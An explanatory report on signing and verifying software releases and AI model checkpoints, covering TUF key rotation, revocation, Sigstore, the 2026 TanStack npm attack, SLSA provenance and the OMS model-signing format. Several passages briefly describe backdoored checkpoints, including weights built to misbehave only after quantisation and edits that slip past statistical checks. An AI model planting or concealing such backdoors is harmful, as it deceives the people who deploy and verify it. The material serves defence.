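This makes retired root keys dangerous. A machine that still has version 3 will accept any version 4 signed by enough of version 3's keys. If a thief finds two of those keys in an old safe, they can take over that machine, even though everyone else stopped trusting the keys years ago. The publisher should therefore destroy retired root keys once it has signed the new root file. It still has to keep the old root files available, but these are public.

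An attacker who has enough current root keys can sign a root file that lists only their own keys for every role. Updaters will accept it and then reject everything the publisher signs. According to the specification, safe recovery from this is "nearly impossible", and the publisher should assume that the attacker has installed malware on affected machines.

The publisher then has to give users a new root file by a route that doesn't depend on the stolen keys, such as a fresh installation from a source they already trust. This is the same problem as delivering the first root file, which TUF leaves to each publisher. Morphir, an open-source project with a similar design, includes its first root file in the program. An administrator can also install a different one, or a user can import one after inspecting it. If Morphir has to replace that first file, users will need to explicitly establish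 trust in the new one.

### Revocation and the date of the theft

App publishers often use certificates instead of TUF. If someone steals a certificate's private key, the publisher asks the certification authority to revoke the certificate. The authority then adds the certificate's serial number to a signed certificate revocation list, or reports the certificate as revoked when a machine queries its status through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Users' machines can rely on either one because the thief can't forge it without the authority's key.

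The publisher also depends on the authority's security. Samuel and colleagues warn that if an attacker obtains a fraudulent authority certificate, it may be hard to revoke, because many programs read the certificate itself to find out where to check for revocation.

If revocation cancelled every signature the key had ever made, years of honest releases would stop working. Trusted timestamps prevent this. After signing a file, the publisher sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service with a reliable clock. The authority adds the time, signs the digest and the time together, and returns the result, which the publisher distributes with the file. (TUF's timestamp role does a different job, since it shows which snapshot is current.)

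A trusted timestamp proves that a signature existed by a certain time. A thief can get one for a malicious file, but it will show a date after the theft. The date inside an OpenPGP signature gives no such protection, because a thief can backdate it.

Suppose the publisher signs release A on 10 January and a thief copies the key on 20 February. The publisher signs release B on 5 March, the thief signs a malicious file on 12 March, and the publisher discovers the theft on 1 April. All three files have trusted timestamps. The result depends on the date from which the authority revokes the certificate:

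| Revocation takes effect from | Release A | Release B | Malicious file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 20 February, when the theft happened | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 April, when the publisher discovered it | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Revoking a stolen key from the date of discovery leaves valid any malicious files the thief signed before then. Revoking it from the date of the theft rejects those files, but also rejects legitimate releases signed after the theft, which the publisher has to sign again with a new key. Often the publisher won't know when the theft happened, because its own log doesn't show the thief's signatures. A transparency log, a public record of signatures, would help only if users' machines rejected signatures that weren't in it. Choosing the earliest plausible date is usually safer, although the publisher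 then has to sign more files again.

Revocation doesn't protect a computer that never receives notice of it. An offline computer may have a revocation list from last year that doesn't include the stolen key's certificate. A connected computer may also accept the certificate if an attacker blocks its requests to the certificate authority, since many programs proceed when they get no response.

Samuel and colleagues call a revocation message explicit revocation and an expiry date implicit revocation. Expiry works offline because the machine needs only a clock. But legitimate files also stop verifying unless the publisher keeps renewing them, and an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired file look current. They recommend a lifetime of a day or two for timestamp files if mirrors update daily, and possibly several years for root files. If root files expired quickly, users who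 had been away couldn't tell an old file from an attack, and the publisher would have to use its most valuable keys more often.

### Replacing keys before anyone steals them

A publisher may never discover a theft. Planned rotation, which means replacing keys on a schedule, limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices.

Fedora, for example, uses a separate key pair for each release. If somebody steals the Fedora 42 key, a machine that trusts only the Fedora 43 key will reject anything they sign with it. According to Milnes, Fedora also uses a separate key pair for each release of EPEL, a collection of extra packages for Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar systems.

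This protection depends on users' machines not trusting every key at once. In Milnes's instructions for checking a Fedora 43 download, users give `gpgv` a keyring, a file that can hold many public keys, and `gpgv` accepts a signature from any of them. If the keyring still contains an older release's key, a thief who has that key can sign a fake Fedora 43 image. Listing one permitted key for each release would prevent this.

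OpenStack, an open-source project that makes software for running cloud services, replaces its keys each development cycle. OpenStack's *Signing System* describes a master key that certifies a second key, called a subkey, for signing releases. The subkey is stored unencrypted on some build machines so that programs can use it unattended. The master key is stored encrypted on an administrative server, so it is better protected than the subkey but not offline like a TUF root key.

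OpenStack's instructions give the example of a key created on 7 July 2016 that expires 210 days later, on 2 February 2017. If a thief were equally likely to copy it on any day of that period, they would have it for an average of 105 days before it expired. They could still sign files after that and backdate the signatures, so users should be suspicious of a newly published file signed with an expired key.

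OpenStack's administrators sign each new master key with the previous one before using it, so users who trusted the old key have some reason to trust the new one. This works for a planned change, but after a theft the thief can sign a successor too, which is the same weakness that Fedora's key replacement had in 2008. OpenStack also publishes the new key's fingerprint on its releases website, so users can check the key separately.

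OpenStack creates a revocation certificate along with each master key and encourages administrators to keep copies. The certificate is a statement, signed in advance, that the key is no longer valid. Administrators can publish it even if they have lost the master key or forgotten its passphrase and so can't sign a new statement. Someone who steals the certificate can't sign releases with it but can revoke a good key, so administrators should store copies securely.

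### What is different about model files

After a signing key is stolen, a publisher doesn't have to redistribute a genuine model checkpoint, even one that is 300 GB. It can sign the small manifest again with the new key. Users can then check the copy they already have by recomputing its digests and comparing them with those in the manifest.

Withdrawing a bad checkpoint is harder because people copy models so widely. Model hubs, the websites where developers share models, can remove a file quickly. Hugging Face removed one model within two days of a report that it gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). But removing a model from a hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

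Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* that one major model release often leads to thousands of derivatives, including fine-tuned and quantized versions. These files have different digests from the original, so the publisher's list of bad digests won't identify them. A back door in a malicious checkpoint could survive in some of them long after everybody has rejected the original. The publisher should still announce the bad digests so that people who made derivatives can check what they started from.

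Many people load a model from their own disk for years after downloading it. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the stored copy so that malicious code runs each time the user loads it, even without a network connection. A check at download can't detect this later change. TUF's protection also ends at download, because TUF has no control over a verified file once another program receives it.

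The loading program should therefore check the digests again, but it is less clear what it should do about expiry. Suppose a laboratory downloads a checkpoint with a targets list that expires after 30 days, then uses it for two years on an isolated computer. Refusing to load the checkpoint on day 31 would stop legitimate work, but if the program ignored expiry, the laboratory would never learn about a theft. One compromise would be to enforce expiry when someone downloads a model. When someone loads it later, the program could require matching digests and show a warning with the age of its latest revocation information.

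Someone can still carry that information to an isolated computer by hand. ENISA includes such transfers among the ways organisations distribute updates. A new malicious checkpoint also has to arrive by hand, so whoever brings a checkpoint on a disk should bring the latest TUF files or revocation list with it. They should fetch these separately from the checkpoint, because an attacker who supplied both could include old versions. Someone would also need to bring new information regularly, perhaps monthly, for models already on the computer.

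### Do model hubs use TUF?

There is little sign that any major model hub protected its models with TUF or an equivalent in 2026. Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented safeguards of Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They found malware scanning, human review, warnings and badges for verified organisations, but listed no system of publisher signatures with replaceable keys. Only Hugging Face had comprehensive automatic scanning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) also lists several kinds of scanning for Hugging Face. Both studies focus on malicious code and don't cover every hub, so they could have missed one that signs its models.

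TUF can support a site where many developers publish independently. The holders of the top-level targets keys can delegate by authorising each developer's keys to sign only that developer's files. Someone who steals one developer's key then can't use it to replace another developer's work. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype of this for PyPI, the main repository of Python libraries, which then held just over 8,000. The prototype's snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, and it changed whenever anybody published a new version.

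Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq and colleagues. If each needed as much space as a library in that prototype, the snapshot would be about 390 MB, or 120 MB compressed, and updaters would have to download it often. Leaving out the digests would make it smaller, but would let a thief with a developer's targets keys forge that developer's list without the snapshot or timestamp keys. The snapshot would need far fewer entries if the hub signed lists that each covered many developers' models, but users would then rely on the hub's keys instead of the developers'.

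An AI developer with a few dozen checkpoints could avoid the problem by running its own TUF repository and using the hub only as a mirror. The repository's snapshot would be tiny, and a thief who broke into the hub couldn't make updaters accept a different checkpoint. But users would need loading software that supports TUF and already has the developer's root file.

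## Do short-lived keys remove the risk?

A publisher could avoid having to replace a stolen long-term key by not keeping one. With Sigstore, an open-source project, each signature uses a new key, which the signer's computer then discards. Users check for the publisher's login identity, such as an email address, instead of a particular public key.

### From login to signature

Suppose Alice signs a file at noon. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out the sequence:

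1. Alice logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider gives her computer a login token, a short signed statement of who she is, in a standard format called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The example token in Chainguard's *life of a sigstore signature* lasts one minute and is meant only for Sigstore, so a thief couldn't use it to read her email.
2. Her computer generates a key pair in memory. It sends the public half and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
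3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to Alice's email address. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes. Fulcio also enters it in a public log of certificates.
4. Alice's computer signs the file with the private half.
5. It uploads the signature, the certificate and the file's digest to Rekor, a public log of signatures. Rekor returns a signed statement of the time.
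6. The computer discards the private half, which it has never written to disk or sent to Sigstore.

A build machine can do the same with nobody present. GitHub, which hosts many projects' source code, also runs automatic jobs for them. Each job follows a file of instructions called a workflow, and GitHub can give the job a token that names the project and the workflow. The certificate then identifies the workflow instead of a person.

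### What a verifier has to check

Bob downloads Alice's file two years later. Her certificate expired at 12:10 on the day she signed, but Bob only needs evidence that she signed before then. His program fetches Sigstore's current public keys through TUF and checks that:

- Fulcio signed the certificate, and the certificate is in the public log
- the certificate names the identity that Bob expects
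- the signature matches the file and the public key in the certificate
- Rekor recorded the signature between 12:00 and 12:10.

Checking for the expected identity is the most important check and the easiest to leave out. Anybody can get a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so Mallory can log in as Mallory, sign a malicious file and pass every other check. Bob should also specify the login provider, because a careless provider might let Mallory claim Alice's address. For an automatic build, he should specify the project, the workflow and the branch (the line of development that the job built from). Otherwise he might accept a signature from a minor test job in the same project.

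Bob still has to learn the right identity from somewhere he trusts, such as a TUF targets list or his organisation's settings. This is the same problem as getting a genuine public key, but an identity can stay the same for years while the keys behind it change daily.

If every check passes, Bob knows that somebody logged in as Alice signed the file at about that time, though not necessarily Alice herself.

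### How a public log resists tampering

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and continues until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log. It signs this root together with the time. To prove that an entry is in a log of eight entries, Rekor has to supply only three other digests, which Bob's program can use to recompute the root. For a log of a billion entries, it has to supply about 30.

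If somebody alters an old entry, the root changes and is no longer consistent with the roots other people saved. A dishonest log operator could still keep two histories and show one to Bob and the other to Alice. To catch this, independent parties run monitors, programs that regularly check that old entries are still present and compare roots with each other.

Publishers can also use a monitor to search for their own names. If Alice finds a certificate that she didn't request, somebody has probably got into her account or into Fulcio.

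### What an attacker goes after instead

A thief who copies Alice's key from memory at 12:01 has nine minutes to use it. After that, Rekor's timestamp will be later than the certificate's expiry, and Bob's program will refuse the signature. A thief who can log in as Alice is much more dangerous, since they can get a new certificate whenever they like until somebody notices. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, but OIDC gives no way to check whether an account has one.

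The table below follows Sigstore's own analysis, with a row for the build machine, which that analysis doesn't treat separately.

| What the attacker controls | What they can sign | How the publisher might find out or recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's login account | Anything that users accept from Alice | Unexpected log entries in her name; the provider has to restore the account |
| The login provider | Anything from anyone who uses that provider | Unexpected log entries under many names |
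| The build machine | Anything that users accept from the project's workflow | Log entries that look normal, unless somebody compares them with planned releases |
| Fulcio | Anything, in anyone's name | Unexpected certificates in the public log; Sigstore replaces Fulcio's key |
| Rekor | Nothing new by itself, but it can make a late signature look timely or deny a genuine one | Monitors may notice changes to old entries |
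| Sigstore's root keys | Anything, by replacing Fulcio and Rekor | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore's administrators can't recover by themselves |

Fulcio and Rekor have long-lived keys. Fulcio's is more valuable to a thief than a single publisher's key, such as Fedora's release key, because it lets the thief impersonate every publisher that uses Fulcio rather than just one. An organisation can run its own copy of Fulcio to avoid depending on the public one, but it then has another key to protect.

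Sigstore guards against this with an offline root, as TUF recommends. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys, which they first used in a public ceremony. The threat model describes a threshold of three signatures out of five. If somebody stole Fulcio's key, the root keyholders could revoke it from a stated time.

The offline root doesn't prevent such a theft, because Fulcio signs certificates all day and needs its key online. Sigstore says Fulcio "must be hardened", but neither document specifies what hardware holds Fulcio's key or Rekor's. The logs are therefore an important part of the protection. Users' software should refuse any certificate that isn't in the public log, so a thief with Fulcio's key has to leave a public trace of each false certificate.

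### 84 malicious versions in six minutes

TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building websites, had no long-lived publishing key to steal. It used trusted publishing, in which npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, accepts a login token from a project's release workflow instead of a stored password. On 11 May 2026, an attacker used this system to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages.

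traeai's *Postmortem* is a repost of the account that TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote the same day. An outsider proposed a change to the source code, and one of TanStack's routine checks ran the proposed code automatically. That code left altered files in a store that the release job also used. The outsider then withdrew the change. Nearly eight hours later, maintainers merged two unrelated and honest changes, and each merge started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code ran inside it, obtained its login token and published packages directly to npm.

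| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:29 | The altered files enter the shared store |
| 19:15 | The first honest merge starts a release job |
| 19:20:39 | npm receives the first malicious versions |
| 19:20:47 | The first job ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | npm receives a second malicious version of each package |
| 19:26:20 | The second job ends in failure |
| about 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
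| about 21:00 | TanStack starts marking all 84 versions as unsafe |

The attacker's code had broken the tests, so both jobs skipped their normal publishing step. npm accepted the packages anyway, because the token was genuine and npm could not tell which part of the job was using it. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that nobody had modified the publishing workflow.

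The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them, and tried to republish any other packages the victim maintained. The worm reached more than 170 packages, some of them from the AI company Mistral. How many people installed the TanStack versions was still unknown when Linsley wrote. One of the TanStack packages normally has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to figures from the security firm Socket in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. At that rate, users would have downloaded it about 119,000 times in the 100 minutes before TanStack began marking the malicious versions as unsafe, though many would have requested an older version.

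The attack was closer to key misuse than to key theft, and TanStack had no key to revoke. It also couldn't remove most of the versions itself, because npm doesn't let a publisher remove a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove them, and Linsley expected the wait to add hours.

### Valid provenance for a malicious file

Each malicious version came with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source, build system and workflow produced a file. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

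Press reports citing the security firm StepSecurity had described the attestations as Build Level 3 under SLSA, a framework that grades how well build systems protect what they produce. SLSA published a response saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

At Level 2, a hosted build system produces the file and signs the provenance. This stops an impostor who builds a similar package elsewhere from claiming that it came from TanStack's repository. It doesn't stop one job from affecting another, or code inside a job from reaching the identity that signs. Level 3 requires the build system to prevent both. In particular, a job must not be able to:

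- put false entries into a store that another job will use
- read the build system's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance
- change the environment in which a later job runs.

The attack broke all three rules, and SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have blocked it. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but the argument seems right for this attack. If the release job had started without files that other jobs could alter, the attacker's code would not have reached it.

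Level 3 doesn't guarantee that the source code is safe or that a project has configured its workflows sensibly. If a maintainer had accepted the malicious change into the source, even a perfectly isolated system would have built it and signed accurate provenance for it. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that it doesn't write itself, which shifts its users' trust to whoever controls that workflow.

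The malicious versions would still have passed if Bob had insisted on the right repository, workflow and branch. SLSA's newer rules for recording how each source change was reviewed probably wouldn't have helped either, since TanStack never accepted the attacker's change and the merges that started the jobs were legitimate.

Independent rebuilding is more promising. Someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. TanStack's source was clean, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the published files. Independent rebuilding requires reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces identical files, and many projects don't have them.

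Malicious packages with valid provenance have continued to appear. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more such versions on 28 August. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, described another compromised package in September, which the security firm CloudSEK had linked to a separate campaign. Both findings come from companies that sell security products, but anyone with the packages can check that the attestations are valid.

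### Who watches the logs?

A transparency log gives the publisher a chance to notice an unauthorised signature, but doesn't block it. Sigstore makes publishers responsible for checking the log. According to its security model, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no outside party monitors the logs.

TanStack learned of its attack from a stranger. Linsley listed "No internal alerting" among the things that could have gone better and wrote that the project needed to monitor its own publishing. He estimated the delay at about 20 minutes, but his timeline shows the report arriving about half an hour after the first malicious version.

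No one seems to have published a count of how many publishers monitor the logs. The closest evidence is *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of a small group of Sigstore users. Eight of them used Rekor, but the researchers heard "very little mention" of monitoring either Rekor or Fulcio's log. Some may have monitored without mentioning it, and the group is too small to give a reliable rate. Still, these users had chosen Sigstore, so the rate among ordinary publishers is probably no higher.

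The tools have also been slow to mature. Sigstore's rekor-monitor program searches the log for a given identity. The security firm Trail of Bits was still preparing it for production use in December 2025, with funding from the Open Source Security Foundation (*Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, 2025). According to Sigstore's threat model, the program matches only exact names, which suits one person or workflow but is awkward for an organisation with hundreds.

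Searching the log for a name would have given TanStack only a weak signal, because the malicious entries carried the same identity as every genuine release. A maintainer who received an email for each entry might have ignored them. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) recommends comparing log entries with internal records to check whether each event was authorised. For TanStack, the useful record was the job's result. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

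Even a perfect alert of this kind would have come too late for the first batch, because npm received those versions eight seconds before the job failed. But the second batch arrived almost five and a half minutes later, so a program that suspended the workflow's right to publish at the first failure could have prevented about half of the 84 versions. Such a program would have depended on the attacker's mistake of breaking the tests. Linsley considered TanStack lucky that this happened, since a more careful attacker might have published unnoticed for hours longer.

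Users can benefit from other people's monitoring by waiting before they install new versions. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited until a version is three days old before proposing it. That delay would have been more than long enough in this case. It doesn't apply to security updates, though, and it works only if someone examines new versions before everyone else installs them.

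### Would an isolated signing service have stopped the attack?

An isolated signing service like Fedora's keeps its key away from the build machine, but the attacker in May didn't need a key, just a way to make the release job's request look genuine. Security therefore depends on who or what may request a signature and what the service checks before signing.

The table compares several arrangements. Nobody has tested them against this attack, so the results are inferences from how the attack worked. The last column assumes a more careful attacker whose code passes the tests.

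| What requests the signature | Attack of 11 May | More careful attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The release job, with its own login token, as with Sigstore | Signed | Signed |
| The release job, with a stored passphrase for an isolated service | Signed, and the attacker can keep the passphrase | Signed |
| A separate program that submits files only from successful jobs | Refused | Signed |
| A separate program that also rebuilds the files on a clean machine | Refused | Refused, if builds are reproducible |
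| A person who approves each release | Refused, if they notice the failed job | Probably signed |

If its passphrase is stored, the isolated signing service does worse than Sigstore, because a stolen passphrase works until someone changes it, while TanStack's login token soon expired. Isolation would have helped only if a separate machine had decided what to submit for signing. Fedora's Robosignatory is closer to this arrangement, but it would still submit a malicious file from a build that appeared to succeed.

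A signing service that refuses to sign an attacker's release protects only people whose software requires the publisher's signature. In May, a valid login token was enough to publish a package on npm, so npm would have accepted the attacker's unsigned versions even if TanStack had also signed its releases with an isolated service.

GitHub, which runs npm, has since added some of the missing separation. With staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, the release job can submit a new version of a package, but a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before it is published. In June, GitHub also stopped less trusted jobs from altering the store they share with other jobs, which closes the particular route into TanStack's release job.

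Projects have to opt in to staged publishing, and how well it protects them depends on what the maintainer checks before approving a release. A maintainer should question a request to publish 42 packages from a failed job, but the same request from a successful job might look like an ordinary release. To catch a careful attacker, the maintainer would need to compare the staged files with a clean build.

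heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack also removed the risky trigger from its automatic checks, switched off the shared stores and locked the outside tools its jobs use to exact versions. These changes were to the build system and left TanStack's signing method as it was. PyPI's *security model* similarly advises Python developers that trusted publishing and attestations don't replace limits on who can start a publishing workflow.

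## How is a model checkpoint signed and verified?

A checkpoint is usually a directory of files, and the largest can be tens of gigabytes each. A publisher could sign every file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that somebody could mix genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still verify. If the publisher instead signs one archive of all the files, users have to download the whole archive again whenever a small configuration file changes.

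The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids both problems by putting one signature on a manifest of the whole directory. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June 2025, two months after version 1.0 of a Python library that implements it.

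### Three layers in one file

To sign a checkpoint, the library computes a digest of each file and lists the digests in a manifest. It then builds the signature file in three layers:

| Layer | What it contains | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in-toto statement | The manifest, with a label for the type of claim | Tells a program what the signer is claiming about which files |
| DSSE envelope | The statement and the signature on it | Keeps the two together, so nobody has to match up separate files |
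| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, with a public key or certificate and any transparency log entry | Gives the user's program the material for checking the signature |

DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. The library uses a Sigstore bundle even when the publisher signs with an ordinary key and doesn't otherwise use Sigstore. It saves the bundle as one file, `model.sig` by default, and leaves the model files unchanged.

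This layout also prevents the trick that worked on Fedora's checksum files, where one program checked the signed text and another read a different part of the file. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library, the code that checks the signature returns the manifest it has verified, and the library compares that manifest with the files on disk.

### A 200 GB example

Suppose a developer releases a model with four 50 GB weight files. (Red Hat gave 50 GB as Hugging Face's limit for a single file in 2025.) The manifest has six entries:

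| File | Size | Digest in the manifest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `weights-1` | 50 GB | 32 bytes |
| `weights-2` | 50 GB | 32 bytes |
| `weights-3` | 50 GB | 32 bytes |
| `weights-4` | 50 GB | 32 bytes |
| `config.json` | a few kB | 32 bytes |
| `tokenizer.json` | a few MB | 32 bytes |

The six digests total 192 bytes. With file names and labels, the statement is perhaps a kilobyte or two. The signing program computes a SHA-256 digest of the statement and a short header, then signs that 32-byte digest with the private key. A hardware key store or remote signing server therefore never has to receive the 200 GB checkpoint.

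To verify the model, the user's program first checks the signature on the statement. If that is good, it computes fresh digests of the files and compares them with the signed ones. Different kinds of tampering fail at different points:

| Change after signing | Why verification fails |
| --- | --- |
| An attacker replaces `weights-2` | Its new digest differs from the signed one |
| An attacker adds a program file | The directory has seven files and the manifest has six |
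| `config.json` is missing | The directory has five files and the manifest has six |
| An attacker swaps the names of `weights-1` and `weights-2` | Each digest is now next to the wrong name |
| An attacker replaces `weights-2` and edits the manifest to match | The signature no longer matches the statement |

In a test, Red Hat deleted `config.json` from a signed copy of a small IBM model, and the program reported "Signature mismatch". That message was slightly misleading, because the signature was still valid and only the files had changed. According to Sigstore's release notes, version 1.1.0 of the library gives more detailed errors.

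Publishers and users can choose to weaken this protection. By default the library skips only files that belong to Git, the version-control system. A signer can tell it to skip others, such as a README, and since version 1.1.0 the signature records these exceptions so that verifiers skip the same files. Verification won't detect changes an attacker makes to a skipped file. A user can also choose to ignore any file that isn't in the manifest. This is convenient if a download tool leaves its own files in the directory, but it removes the protection against added files, which would be dangerous with a model loader that runs any code it finds there.

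Version 1.0 also had a serious bug in its command-line program. When verification failed, the program also printed that verification had passed and returned a success exit code. An automatic pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, so anyone who set up a pipeline in April 2025 should check which version it uses.

### How long hashing takes

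At 1 GB per second, hashing 200 GB takes about 200 seconds, but actual speeds depend heavily on the machine. In an early benchmark, Sigstore signed Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, in 2.1 seconds on a computer with 48 virtual processors and in about two minutes on one with two. At the same rates, the 200 GB model would take 30 seconds on the first computer and half an hour on the second. Sigstore ran each test only once, with a pre-1.0 version of the program. The faster computer had 200 GB of memory, so it may not have had to read the model from disk.

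The faster computer hashed several parts of the model at once. SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end, so extra processors don't help with one long file. The program therefore cut large files into 1 GB pieces, called shards, and computed a digest of each. A method without sharding took 12.2 seconds on the same computer. In the 200 GB example, a sharded manifest would have 50 entries for each weight file and 202 in all, but would take up only a few tens of kilobytes.

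*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports slower hashing. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If each parameter takes four bytes, the slowest rate was about 0.25 GB per second, and hashing the 200 GB model at that rate would take more than 13 minutes.

### Where the private key is

OMS doesn't tie publishers to one kind of key. The library's README, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes these options:

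| Option | Where the private key is | What the user needs for verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigstore identity | In the signing machine's memory, until the program discards it | The expected login identity and login provider |
| Ordinary key pair | Normally in a file on the signing machine | The publisher's public key |
| Certificate | Normally in a file on the signing machine | A certificate the user already trusts |
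| Hardware key, through PKCS#11 | Inside the device | The matching public key or a trusted certificate |

The library uses a Sigstore identity by default. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this for every training pipeline, partly because a public log then records each signature. The library makes no public log entry for the other signing options, so publishers who use them need to keep their own records.

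An ordinary key in a file is the easiest option to try, but it is also the easiest to steal. Version 1.1.0, released in October 2025, added hardware support, but only for elliptic-curve keys on NIST P-256, P-384 and P-521, so a device that holds only an RSA or Ed25519 key won't work. The publisher can put the device's PIN in the signing command or in a separate file. Putting it in the command has the same drawback as putting a passphrase in one of Sigul's scripts.

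PKCS#11 could also connect OMS to an isolated signing service. Siguldry's module makes a remote signing server look like a local device, so in principle the library could send the server a digest and get back a signature, if the server has a suitable key.

Whichever option the publisher chose, the user can't trust the key or certificate inside the bundle without checking it, since an attacker could have put it there. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has the user decide whether to trust the signer's identity before validating the signature. The OMS library requires the user to supply the expected key, certificate or identity.

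The name on a model's web page isn't a safe substitute for a verified signature. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), working group leader Mihai Maruseac says that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that users can't rely on the name.

### Conversion, quantisation and fine-tuning

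Any change to a file's bytes makes verification fail, even if the model behaves as before. Converting weights to another file format may preserve every number but arrange them differently, which changes the bytes. Dividing the four 50 GB files into ten 20 GB files also breaks the match with the manifest.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular purpose, changes its weights. If the fine-tuner publishes only an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments, users can still verify the original weights with the original signature, but they need another signature for the adapter.

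Quantisation causes the most trouble in practice. It stores each weight with fewer bits, for example about 4 instead of 16, so a 200 GB model shrinks to a little over 50 GB. People who run models on their own computers often download quantised files in a format called GGUF. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the person who makes such a file is usually not the original developer. A user may therefore have a valid signature from the developer for files they never run.

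### Linking a derived model to its parent

The person who quantises a model can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who published it. To link the file to the original, they can sign a statement that contains the digests of both. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that includes those two digests, the quantisation method, a digest of the program used and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. This is one person's proposal to the IETF, the internet's standards body, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed.

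A signed statement of parentage can be false, since someone could insert a back door into the quantised model and still name the genuine original as its parent. Sharif suggests rejecting models with unusually large errors in some layers, but Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could evade this kind of statistical check.

The alternative is to repeat the quantisation and check whether the result is identical. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. An outsider could obtain the main ingredients for 148 of them. But none recorded the full set-up of the computer that made the file, partly because GGUF has no field for this information, so none met the researchers' standard for independent checking.

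The set-up matters because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and works out 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If it combines the two steps and rounds only at the end, it gets 1.21 − 1.2 = 0.01. Only some compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable programs, combine steps like this. During quantisation, such a tiny difference can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, and so the bytes it stores.

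The researchers then tried to recreate files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. When they also supplied the right compiler setting and, for some models, the number of bits used in each part, they matched seven of eight files on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The sample is small, but the results suggest publishers could make many quantised files checkable by recording a little more information. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the machines tested, with almost no loss of quality, though the quantisation program doesn't use it by default.

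Even an exact match can't rule out a malicious original. An attacker can design weights that behave well until someone quantises them and badly afterwards, even if that person acts honestly.

For popular models, the simplest solution is for the original developer to make the quantised versions and sign each one. That can't cover the thousands of derivatives that other people make, so a standard way to record which model a derivative came from would still help. OMS currently allows only one kind of claim in each signature file. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue raised with the library's developers, gives examples of further claims, including how a model was built and which foundation models it contains.

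Maruseac says version 2 will combine such claims in one file, and gives quantisation as an example. The group first proposed one signed claim per line, but an attacker could then delete a line to hide a bad test result or an embarrassing parent model, and the other lines would still be valid. The group hadn't settled on a format when he spoke in July 2026.

### Checking at download and at load

A check at download can't detect later changes to the stored files. Maruseac mentions the option of verifying the model once and then moving it to storage where nobody can alter it. If people or programs can still write to the storage, the user should check the model again before loading it.

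Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model before every use, and cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A check at load would detect such sabotage unless the insider could also get the altered files signed.

Running the verification command just before loading still leaves a short gap in which someone could replace a file. To close that gap, the loading program has to hash the same bytes that it puts into memory. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, does this on the GPU, the processor that runs the model. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes many at once and combines the results. For models, it was up to 269 times as fast as the CPU they compared it with. It also works when weights go straight from storage to the GPU, where a conventional hashing program wouldn't have access to them.

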